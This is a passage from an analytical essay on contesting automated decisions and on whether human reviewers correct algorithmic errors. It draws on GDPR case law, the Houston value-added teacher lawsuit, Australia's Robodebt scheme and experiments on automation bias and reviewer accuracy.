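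Critics reply that this holds software to a higher standard than people. A recruiter may not know why she disliked an applicant, and may have thought of her stated reason afterwards. That is a fair objection to a right that applies only to software, but it could equally be a reason to expect more of human institutions when a decision is serious. Software also deserves closer scrutiny because a bad rule in a widely used system affects far more people than one recruiter's bad judgement.

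Some critics would rather have independent experts test these systems, much as regulators test medicines that patients take without understanding them. Huang and Grote object that this leaves individuals with nothing to do for themselves. Such tests would also miss errors in one person's record, like the one that harmed Catherine Taylor.

### Recourse and contestability

Suppose a lender takes an applicant's income in thousands, subtracts 10 for each missed payment, and approves the loan if the result is at least 30. An applicant with an income of 35,000 and two missed payments scores 15, so the lender refuses her.

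| Record | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Income 35, two missed payments (the lender's record) | 15 | Refused |
| Income 50, two missed payments | 30 | Approved |
| Income 40, one missed payment | 30 | Approved |
| Income 35, one missed payment | 25 | Refused |
| Income 35, no missed payments | 35 | Approved |

If the lender tells her she needs to earn 50, it offers her recourse, a way to get a better decision next time by changing something about herself. This assumes the refusal was right. But suppose she never missed a payment, and the lender recorded both missed payments in error. Then she needs contestability, the ability to have the past decision re-examined and overturned, rather than a better-paid job. Her true score is 35, so her challenge should succeed.

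A mistake in the record doesn't always change the result. If only one of the missed payments is an error, her true score is 25 and the refusal stands. She is still owed the correction, because the next lender may use the same record.

Recourse, or advice on what to change to get a better decision, is valuable when the decision was sound because it lets people make plans that take years. But the advice can mislead. A loan applicant told to earn more might have to change jobs, and a lender that also counted time with the same employer would then lower her score. Huang and Grote also mention the worry that institutions can use such advice to steer how people live.

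### How counterfactual explanations work

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the decision to come out the other way. "You would have got the loan with an income of 50" is one. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed giving people such statements in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). Their method searches for a changed record, *x*′, that would get the desired decision while staying as close as possible to the real record, *x*. It does this by making the following sum as small as it can:

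λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

In the loan example, *f*(*x*′) is the decision on the changed record (1 for approval, 0 for refusal), *y* is the decision she wanted (1), and *d* is the distance between the two records. The weight λ is large enough that the search never returns a record the lender would still refuse.

This method is appealing because a lender can use it without revealing its formula, and almost anyone can understand the answer. But somebody has to decide how to measure the distance between records. If one missed payment counts as much as 12,000 of income, the nearest approved record is one with a higher income. If it counts as only 4,000, the nearest is one with no missed payments. An applicant who receives the income explanation may start looking for a better job. With the other explanation, she would learn that the lender thinks she has missed payments, and she would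 know at once that something was wrong.

Huang and Grote argue that counterfactual explanations serve recourse better than contestability, partly because the lender chooses the distance measure and may prefer explanations that don't expose its mistakes. Recourse and contestability also tend to need different facts. Advice is useful only if it concerns something a person can change, such as her savings, while a complaint of discrimination usually concerns something she can't easily change, such as her race, sex or age.

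Checking for discrimination can take many counterfactuals. A model might still reject a black woman if she were white, or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. Testing every combination of three such features takes seven counterfactuals, and testing ten takes 1,023.

Huang and Grote suggest letting the person judged put her own "what if" questions to the system, with help from a case worker who knows what to ask. She would have to be limited to a certain number of questions, because enough answers could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private data. They accept that this would be expensive and don't say how much expense is reasonable. For errors in the record, they recommend showing people the data and asking whether it is right, which is much cheaper.

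### What evidence should overturn a decision?

Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to start a review from evidence strong enough to reverse the result. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, focus on reversal. They prove that a suspicious counterfactual shows at most that the model makes a mistake somewhere near the person's case. For example, if a lender refuses one applicant and approves another who is almost identical, the mistake may be the approval, not the refusal.

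Huang and Grote identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade a deployer by its own standards. The simplest is evidence that the data were wrong and that correcting them would change the result. The second is relevant evidence that the system never considered. If software flags a student's essay for cheating, she might produce her handwritten notes and the essay's version history. The third is evidence that the basis for a prediction doesn't apply to the person. In their example, a hospital's model flags a vegan as likely to develop chronic fatigue, presumably because vegans often get too little iron. He has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron, so the model may have no good basis for its prediction about him even if it is accurate for vegans in general.

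The remaining kind is disagreement between equally accurate models. Suppose a lender trains ten such models that differ only in arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used in training. Six would refuse the applicant and four would approve her. Whichever decision her data warrant, at least four of the models are wrong about her, so a lender that picks one at random has at least a 40% chance of picking a wrong one.

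Freiesleben and colleagues are right that she should be told this, but it seems a weaker ground for reversal than the other two. It shows that her refusal was partly luck, though most of the models would still refuse her. The sensible response is to look for more evidence about her, which might settle the matter either way.

All three kinds of evidence help hold a deployer to its own aims. They don't help an applicant who thinks the lender's threshold is too strict, or that missed payments from ten years ago shouldn't count. She would have to object to the policy itself.

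### What European law requires

The GDPR gives people a right to contest many solely automated decisions and separately entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun and Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice explained what that information must include. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet.

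The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her the extent to which different data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

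According to *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026), the court saw the main purpose of this information as enabling people to use their other rights, including the right to contest. Its suggestion of counterfactuals doesn't fit that purpose well if they are better at helping people try again than at helping them contest a decision. A company that gives only the most convenient counterfactual might follow the suggestion and still leave the customer unable to find an error.

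A company also can't refuse to explain simply by calling its method a trade secret. A court or data protection authority must weigh the company's interest against the customer's. Mike warns that the result may be a partial disclosure that is of little use for finding errors or bias.

Regulators had already started to ask for more than a list of inputs. In 2022 the Swedish data protection authority fined the bank Klarna, partly because its privacy notice named the types of data it used in credit decisions but not the circumstances that would always lead to a refusal. By that standard, the lender in the example would have to tell applicants in advance that nobody with an income of 35 and two missed payments can get a loan.

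Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right covers most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. It applies when the decision significantly affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision need not be solely automated, so a recruiter who relies on a score may have to explain what part it played.

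However, Article 86 gives no right to have the decision changed, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't provide the same right to an explanation. It also covers only AI systems. The Act's definition of AI is meant to leave out software that only applies rules written by people, so Article 86 probably doesn't cover the loan formula above, although the GDPR would still apply.

### The Houston teachers

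Between 2011 and 2015, Houston's school district rated many of its teachers with EVAAS, a "value-added" model developed by the software company SAS. Such models estimate how much a teacher has contributed to her pupils' progress. According to *Houston Federation of Teachers vs. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a ruling by the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, EVAAS compared the average test-score growth of a teacher's pupils with the state average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty.

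A score below −2 put a teacher in the lowest of five categories. With a standard error of 1.5, a teacher whose pupils' growth was 3.02 points short of the average would score −2.01 and be rated "well below" it, while a teacher whose pupils were 2.98 points short would score −1.99 and be rated "below" it.

Scores based on pupils' performance made up half of a teacher's overall appraisal until 2014. In 2012 the district set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective on these scores. It got rid of 20% to 25% of those teachers annually over the next few years.

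SAS kept its formula secret even from the district, which did not check the scores it received. The district conceded that any teacher who tried to recalculate her own score would fail. The teachers' expert had far more access to the code than a teacher would get, but he could not reproduce the scores either.

Finding a mistake in a score would not have helped a teacher much. The district told teachers that it could not correct one score without paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's scores. Since each score depended on the others, a teacher would have needed her colleagues' data to be sure that her own was right.

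The teachers' union and several teachers sued. Under the US Constitution's guarantee of due process, a public employer that wants to dismiss an employee with a protected job must give reasons detailed enough for the employee to show any error. The judge relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers dismissed over drug tests. An appeals court had overturned their dismissals because their urine samples had been destroyed and could not be retested. The judge thought the teachers' argument was stronger in one respect, because drug tests are well established, whereas experts still disagreed about value-added scores.

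In May 2017 the judge refused to dismiss the due process claim. He reasoned that SAS could keep its secrets, but the district could not use them to fire teachers who were unable to check their scores.

The teachers lost on everything else. They had argued that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational way of judging them, but the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools", and one of the teachers' own experts agreed that the scores were correlated with teachers' effect on test results. The ruling therefore gave much more protection to a teacher whose score was miscalculated than to one whose score was calculated correctly but was a poor measure of her teaching.

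The ruling allowed the due process claim to go to trial, but the two sides settled in October 2017 (Loewus, 2017, *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*). According to the union's press release, reproduced in Ravitch's *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston* (2017), the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not independently test or challenge. The American Federation of Teachers said this ended dismissals over value-added scores in Houston, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

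### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a simple formula. Welfare payments there often depend on what a person earns each fortnight. From July 2015 to November 2019, the government took people's pay from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights in a longer period, and compared the result with the earnings they had reported.

Suppose a woman earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and lived on benefits for the second half. She reported all of this correctly and owes nothing. A system that averages her earnings over the year's 26 fortnights would assign her A$500 for each one, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. Suppose also, to simplify the real rules, that her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight. The system would then calculate that she was overpaid A$200 in each fortnight on benefits, or A$2,600 in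 total. A 10% penalty would raise the debt to A$2,860.

*Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, which the advocacy group Self Employed Australia selected from the official inquiry's report, describes how the scheme reversed the burden of proof. Previously, compliance officers had examined a person's file and used their legal powers to get information from employers. Under Robodebt, the person had to go online and explain any discrepancy herself. If she didn't respond, or her details didn't explain it, the software averaged her income and raised a debt.

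There was some reason to ask her first, because some people had under-reported their income and she might still have had her payslips. But the reviews went back as far as five years, and nobody had warned people to keep their payslips. If a casual worker's old employer ignored her emails, she couldn't make it answer, but the government could.

Justice Murphy wrote in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,100 each. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. He called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration" and thought it should have been obvious that many people on benefits don't earn a steady income.

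A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. It found that officials had received legal advice against averaging before the scheme began, but the 2015 proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging. A pilot had suggested that 60% of the planned reviews would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate. In 2017 officials misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government. He concluded that the scheme was consistent with the law, and it continued for more than two years. The Commission knew of several people who had died by suicide after receiving debts. Prime Minister Albanese's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the Commission's description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

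The Commission referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission, which reported in March 2026. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled another department while the proposal was being prepared, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The report cleared the other four people. The anti-corruption body did not refer the two officials to prosecutors, partly because their key admissions could not be used in a criminal trial.

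The government refunded the money and cancelled the remaining debts. A class action settlement added about A$112 million, paid in 2022. When Justice Murphy approved that settlement, he saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission then found much more such evidence, and the claimants appealed. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. SBS, an Australian broadcaster, reported that about 125,000 registered claimants would share it, which averages A$3,800 each. People who want an individual assessment of the harm they suffered can expect payments to start in mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

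### How many people appeal?

All 433,000 people in the class action had good grounds to challenge a debt, yet the government collected money from 88% of them. Some had no choice, because the government took the money from their benefits or tax refunds. Others presumably paid because they believed the debt letter or could not face disputing it.

Under Texas law, Houston teachers facing dismissal had a right to a hearing where they could bring a representative, present evidence and cross-examine witnesses. Such a hearing is of little use if the main evidence is a score that nobody there can check. The teachers' union identified 12 members whose contracts the district had moved to end over low scores. All 12 resigned, retired or moved to other posts without going through a hearing.

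KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that private insurers in America's Medicare Advantage programme refused about 3.2 million requests for advance approval of treatment in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of these refusals, and 81.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part. This suggests that an appeals process can leave many wrong refusals uncorrected because few people appeal. The figures are weak evidence of how accurate software is, since people also make these decisions.

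Out of 1,000 refusals, about 117 led to an appeal, and 96 of those appeals succeeded. The other 883 refusals were probably correct more often, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. But if even a fifth of them were wrong, about 177 mistakes went uncorrected, nearly twice as many as were corrected on appeal.

### What a working appeal needs

Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) that the United States should give people an individual right to contest decisions made by AI, in addition to audits and other checks on whole systems. They classify such rights by whether the law sets precise rules for an appeal or only a general standard, and by whether it provides only a procedure or also establishes grounds on which a person is entitled to win. They describe the GDPR's right as "barely articulated" (quoted by Freiesleben and colleagues).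 A deployer that has to fill in the details has an incentive to choose an inexpensive procedure.

American law sets precise rules for disputes over credit card bills. If a customer disputes a charge in writing within 60 days, the card company must acknowledge the complaint within 30 days and resolve it within 90. It can't try to collect the disputed amount in the meantime. The customer can use this right without understanding how the card company's software works.

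To appeal an automated judgement, a person first needs to be told specifically what it is based on. Rubel and colleagues describe Carmen Arroyo, who wanted her son Mikhail to live with her after an accident left him unable to walk, speak or care for himself. Her apartment complex used a screening product, CrimSAFE, which reported that he had a disqualifying criminal record. He had never been convicted of a crime. The report did not include the date, nature or outcome of any charge, so the manager who turned him away did not know what Mikhail was supposed to have done, and his mother had nothing specific to dispute.

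The person judged also needs to see the data about her and know roughly how much each part counted. Privacy International's *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work* (2026) recommends that employers publish a register of the algorithms they use to manage workers, with the source and relative importance of each input. A worker would also need her own data, because the register would not reveal an error in her file. Letting people check their data would also partly answer Huq's objection that reviewers can't tell justified appeals from unjustified ones. A reviewer may struggle to judge whether an applicant is reliable but can usually find out whether a missed payment belongs to someone else.

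A deployer that wants to take something away from someone, such as money or a job, should have to prove its case. A lender can reasonably ask a loan applicant for evidence of her income, because she wants its money. But the government acted unreasonably when it made people on benefits disprove a debt it had calculated from an assumption it had no evidence for.

Someone must then have the power to change the result, because an appeal is of little use if the person hearing it has to accept the score. A whistleblower said that Robodebt staff were not allowed to check the automated results against evidence that people or their employers had already provided. In Houston, the judge doubted that a hearing officer could freely disregard the scores the district used to define an ineffective teacher.

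The harm should also stop during an appeal. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government generally not pursue a debt while someone is disputing it. The government loses fairly little by waiting a few months to collect a genuine debt, but a poor family made to pay before the dispute is settled could be left without rent money. Pausing is much harder in hiring, because an employer can't keep a post open for everyone it rejects. Job applicants therefore need notice early enough to correct their data before the employer decides.

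A successful appeal should lead the deployer to look for everyone else affected by the same fault. If a faulty rule harms 1,000 people and 100 of them appeal and win, the other 900 are no better off unless somebody fixes the rule and reopens their cases. The Royal Commission recommended a system for alerting senior officials to tribunal decisions that raise important legal issues. It also wanted the tribunal to publish its significant first-instance decisions on social security, so that one person's win could help others with the same problem.

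Deployers can often do this without waiting for people to come forward, because they know whom they have judged. Australia's government had a record of every debt it had raised, and it refunded hundreds of thousands of people. But compensation under the 2026 settlement goes only to eligible people who registered by 15 May that year.

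## Does a human reviewer correct the machine's mistakes?

Appeals help only people who complain, so many deployers promise a human in the loop, a person who must approve each decision, or may change it, before it takes effect. This reduces the number of mistakes only if the reviewer corrects more than she adds.

Suppose a benefits office's software gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. A reviewer checks every case, catches 10% of the errors and wrongly overrides 5% of the correct results. She fixes 10 errors but introduces 45 new ones, so the office ends up with 135 errors instead of the 100 it would have had if she had approved everything unread.

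Review reduces the number of errors only if

error rate × catch rate > share of correct results × wrongful override rate

In the example, the left side is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and the right side is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. In the table, the wrongful override rate stays at 5% and the quality of the software varies.

| Software errors per 1,000 cases | Correct results the reviewer spoils | Share of errors she must catch to break even |
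|---|---|---|
| 300 | 35 | 12% |
| 100 | 45 | 45% |
| 50 | 47.5 | 95% |
| 20 | 49 | Impossible |

The better the software, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on it. The reviewer may also catch a smaller share of its mistakes, because people pay less attention to a system that is usually right. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua that found signs of this "falling asleep at the wheel". Experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI, but with higher-quality AI they did worse than inexperienced recruiters.

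### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it as one would other evidence. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, describes how it can lead an official to follow wrong advice that the file contradicts, or to miss a problem because the software raised no alarm. Green cites a study of police in London, who thought a live facial recognition system's matches were correct about three times as often as they were.

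Some groups are less prone to following wrong machine advice than others. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at West Point, the American military academy, followed wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the general public. The cadets' training may explain the difference, but so may the kind of people who become cadets. Green reports that automation bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to verify the output.

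People can also trust software too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which people turned against an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it did better than humans overall. In the formula, automation bias lowers the catch rate and algorithm aversion raises the wrongful override rate.

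A reviewer can follow the machine when it agrees with her prejudices and override it when it doesn't, which is called selective adherence. This is worse than random carelessness because the mistakes repeatedly fall on the same groups. Green cites evidence that American judges often detain defendants whom a risk tool recommended releasing, and that they often treat black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

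Green and Yiling Chen found similarly mixed results in experiments published in 2019. According to Green's summary, algorithmic advice can make people's predictions more accurate, but people usually misjudge when to depart from it, and racial bias affects how they use it.

### Hiring and lending professionals

The largest experiment on whether reviewers stop discrimination comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do timed sums and play a game in which they chose how much borrowed money to return. They then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, while the "fair" models used neither.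 The generic models favoured men strongly and Germans less so.

Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose one from each pair. Some had no AI advice, some had advice from a fair model and some had advice from a generic model. The researchers told them which kind they had, and that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate. Part of their pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had performed.

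The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, but they didn't follow either very closely. Even when the system graded one applicant two steps above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice, whichever system it came from.

The AI's advice still influenced participants. Without it, they somewhat favoured women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model they favoured men instead. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair model did not reduce bias by nationality.

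Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, and that they followed the generic model more often when it shared their preferences. The evidence for this selective adherence is weak, because participants' own preferences affected their choices just as much when they had no AI. Suppose one recruiter would pick a certain man 55% of the time and another would pick him 45% of the time. If a recommendation to pick him adds five percentage points for each of them, the first picks him 60% of the time and the second 50%. The first recruiter agrees with the AI more often, even though it influenced both equally.

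In follow-up interviews, 13 participants saw their role as representing their employer and put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness. A deployer that relies on such people to resist a biased system would have to make clear that it wants them to.

### Which mistakes people notice

Beck and colleagues tested several popular ideas for making reviewers more careful. They asked 2,784 people in the United States to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The task didn't involve judging people, but every figure had a known right answer, so the researchers could measure how often reviewers missed errors and how often they wrongly overrode correct figures.

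A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants made no clear difference. Starting with three wrong suggestions instead of three right ones also made no clear difference, which counts against the idea that an early visible error destroys trust.

Some participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while others only had to mark it as wrong. The first group rejected fewer suggestions, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but the difference disappeared in a fuller analysis. Many workplaces similarly require recruiters to justify disagreeing with a score but let them agree with one click. This is likely to reduce both good and bad overrides.

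People who were sceptical of AI did better than enthusiasts, mainly because they missed fewer errors. But four of the seven suggestions that counted towards the results were wrong, so scepticism was unusually helpful. Accepting every suggestion would have given an accuracy of only 43%. If reviewers who are right about two thirds of the time checked a system that is right 90% of the time, they could easily make the results less accurate, and the sceptics' extra overrides would do more harm.

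Participants caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong row or year. When spotting the error required understanding the reporting rules, they caught only 31%. A recruiter may similarly notice that software has misread a date on a CV but not that it has used a bad measure of ability.

### When people and software do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, a fairly small difference. Because the comparison is with whichever did better alone, this doesn't mean that AI advice made people worse than they would have been without it. The combination tended to do better than either alone when humans were better than the AI at the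 task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This fits the table above.

Kaya and Bogers found a more encouraging result at Jobindex, a Danish recruitment company where Kaya works. Its software suggests 100 candidates for each job, and recruiters can look through them or skip them and search the CV database themselves. The study covers 58,765 jobs between 2023 and 2025. It measures the ratio of women's chances of being contacted to men's, among people in the database, so 1 means equal chances.

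| Who chose the candidates | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| Software alone (its top suggestions) | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the suggestions | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who looked at the suggestions first | 0.85 |

The recruiters couldn't see names, photos or gender. Those who looked at the software's suggestions approved or rejected them, then searched for other candidates. The ratio was 0.79 for candidates they took from the software's list and 0.88 for those they then found themselves. Kaya and Bogers think seeing the list first improved the later search.

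However, recruiters chose when to use the suggestions, often based on the industry or how hard the job was to fill. The gap between 0.81 and 0.85 may therefore reflect the jobs rather than the method. The comparison also includes everyone with an available CV, whether or not they suited the job, so equal chances wouldn't show that the decisions were correct.

### Checking debt claims

The best recent evidence that software can help reviewers concerns debt collection. When a company sues someone over a debt and the person doesn't respond, an American court can rule for the company by default after checking its paperwork. In Los Angeles, court staff have about four minutes to check more than a dozen requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, examined 188 of these judgments. The files averaged 55 pages, so staff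 would have about four seconds per page. In 4% of the cases, a major defect should have prevented the judgment, and in 10% the company should have been awarded less money.

The researchers built an assistant that checks each requirement and cites the passage it relied on for the reviewer to check. They randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without it. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 26% less time. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that students working alone would have avoided.

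Most of the improvement came from the software. For example, students alone were right about whether the debt was too old 78% of the time, the assistant alone 87%, and the two together 88%. The combination beat the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, but only by one to three percentage points, which could be chance.

In each group, 11 of the 204 reviews involved a defect serious enough to reject the company's claim. The approximate numbers of mistakes are calculated from the study's error rates.

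| | Approving everything | Students alone | Students with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seriously flawed claims approved | 11 | 3 | 2 |
| Other claims wrongly rejected | 0 | 35 | 17 |
| Total mistakes | 11 | 38 | 19 |

The court would make the fewest mistakes by approving every claim, but some mistakes do more harm than others. Approving a flawed claim can cost someone part of her wages for a debt the company can't prove, while rejecting a sound one mostly costs the company money it can better afford to lose. If the first mistake is at least five times as bad as the second, even the students working alone do better than automatic approval. Students who used the assistant stopped more flawed claims than those working alone and wrongly rejected half as many sound ones, which makes the case for review much stronger.

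The students had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, so real court staff might benefit more or less than they did. The researchers plan a year-long study with the court, which should also show whether staff become careless as they get used to the assistant.

### An uncertain result on parole

Reviewers might resist a biased system better if they could see how biased it is. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. In their study, 48 people without legal expertise made parole decisions alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias, in an order that varied between participants. The recommendations and charts were simulated, and the recommendations were right exactly half the time.

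Participants' accuracy stayed at about 60% throughout, but the average gap between their accuracy for black and white candidates fell from 27 percentage points without AI to 17 with recommendations and 11 with the chart. Daish and colleagues conclude that the explanations made decisions fairer.

A simpler explanation is that gaps based on few decisions are larger by chance, and participants made 8 decisions without AI, 16 with recommendations and 32 with the chart. Someone with no racial bias who is right 60% of the time would on average have a gap of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32, which is almost the pattern in the study. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers wouldn't matter, but for this measure they seem to matter a lot. The charts may still help, but a convincing test would need the same number of decisions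 in each condition.

### Can review make a bad system look acceptable?

Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that most evidence suggests people can't do the checking these policies expect of them. He also argues that, because everyone assumes they can, the policies make it easier to adopt systems that would otherwise face more opposition. For example, a legislature that wouldn't let software send people to jail may accept the same software if a judge has to sign each decision.

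Green is particularly critical of relying on frequent overrides as a safeguard. If an agency trusts an algorithm so little that it expects staff to correct it constantly, he thinks it should improve the algorithm or stop using it. The table at the start of this section partly supports him, because reviewers are most likely to help when the software is bad, which is also when there is least reason to use it.

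A defender of human review can reply that the failures of badly designed review aren't evidence against human review in general. Many of the experiments used people without relevant expertise, gave them no feedback and showed them only the facts the software already had. People are less consistent than formulas at combining the same facts, so it isn't surprising that they made the results worse. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most research on oversight either uses artificial checking tasks or is largely theoretical. In a more favourable example from practice, which Green himself cites, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff in Allegheny County overrode many of the errors made by its child welfare tool.

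The reply is sound, but it applies only to review that works, which may not be the kind deployers already have. Green doesn't want to abolish review either. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that its proposed oversight works, before the public decides whether to approve the system. Schwemer and Koivisto similarly argue in *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that the quality, timing and expertise of human input need testing. It seems reasonable to place this burden on deployers, since they cite human review as a reason to trust their systems.

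### What makes review work

A reviewer is most useful when she has information the software lacks. A caseworker who has spoken to a family may know that a missed appointment was due to a hospital stay. If she has only the score and the data behind it, she can catch errors such as a misread form, but weighing the data is a task better suited to a formula. Organisations that use the software could therefore get more from reviewers by having them contact the person being judged than by having them spend longer on the same information.

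She also needs time to use what she knows. De-Arteaga and colleagues' *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites research suggesting that time pressure and complex tasks increase overreliance on software. At Jobindex, the gender balance improved from the CVs recruiters glanced at to those they opened, and again to the people they contacted, which is consistent with more careful thought leading to fairer choices. But more time isn't enough by itself. In the emissions experiment, people who took longer missed fewer errors but also overrode more correct figures.

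Reviewers need the authority to change a result, but American judges have plenty of it and still often depart from risk scores in harmful ways. Review seems to work better when reviewers have to answer for their decisions. According to *Computer Says No* (2021), people who feel accountable examine decisions more thoroughly and use more information, and direct contact with those affected might have a similar effect. A recruiter who is judged only on how quickly she fills posts has little reason to look for wrongly rejected applicants.

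Feedback for reviewers is hard to provide because employers rarely learn how a rejected applicant would have done. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they couldn't tell whether their decisions, or the AI's, were any good. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases. A deployer could collect some of this data by mixing in cases whose correct answers it already knows, then estimating how often reviewers catch the AI's mistakes and how often they override its correct decisions.

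The number of overrides is a poor measure of whether a reviewer corrects the machine's mistakes. If software gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, a perfect reviewer would override those 100 and leave no errors. A reviewer who overrode 100 cases at random would have the same override rate, but would fix about 10 errors and introduce about 90 new ones, leaving about 180 in total.

The reviewer could also form her own opinion before she sees the score. This should help, because she can't be influenced by a number she hasn't seen, and Green cites experiments in which risk scores led people to unknowingly give more weight to risk than to other considerations. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) mentions interfaces designed to make people think before they rely on AI. But there is little direct evidence that this works, and the Danish recruiters did best when they saw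 the software's suggestions first. Forming an opinion first also takes longer, so it suits dismissals better than the first sift of job applications.

A deployer can send reviewers the cases most likely to be wrong. Suppose a system gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, and a reviewer catches 40% of the errors she sees but wrongly overrides 5% of the correct results. If she reviews every case, she fixes 40 errors and adds 45, which leaves 105. If the deployer can instead pick out 200 cases that contain 60 of the errors, she fixes 24 and adds 7, which leaves 83. She can also spend five times as long on each case, which might help her catch more of the errors.

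Barach tested a way to choose which hiring decisions a person should review. His tool changes characteristics such as sex, race and age in a person's record to those of the favoured group, then measures how far the score moves. On census data standing in for job applications, reviewing the 5% of decisions the tool ranked highest would have covered 55% of the people whose result depended on those characteristics, compared with 6% if cases were chosen by group membership. The test favoured the tool, because it defined a harmed person as someone whose result changed when the same characteristics were changed. No human reviewers took part, so the test doesn't show how many of those results they would have corrected.

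Such a tool finds only the errors it is designed to detect. When a screening company confused Catherine Taylor with another woman, changing her sex or race in the file would not have revealed the mistake. A deployer should therefore send reviewers a random sample of the remaining cases, including those where the software's confidence appears highest.

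## When does a decision count as human, and who answers for it?

European law restricts loan refusals that software issues alone. If a clerk approves the refusal first, the restriction may no longer apply, so a lender can have a legal reason to employ a clerk even if the clerk never catches a mistake. Lawmakers have argued since the 1970s about how much a reviewer has to do before the decision counts as human.

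### From a French statute to the GDPR

France passed its data protection act on 6 January 1978, after an outcry over a government plan to link official files on its citizens. Article 2 barred courts from basing a ruling that assessed someone's behaviour, even partly, on an automated profile of that person's character. Officials and private companies could use such a profile in decisions that assessed behaviour, but not as the only basis. Under the rule for courts, a French judge who considered a risk score like COMPAS would probably have broken the law, even if she weighed it alongside other evidence, as Wisconsin allows.

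*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the later European rules to this act. An EU directive of October 1995 adopted only the weaker rule. It gave people a right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affected them and was based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate, for example, their creditworthiness or performance at work. The directive made exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law.

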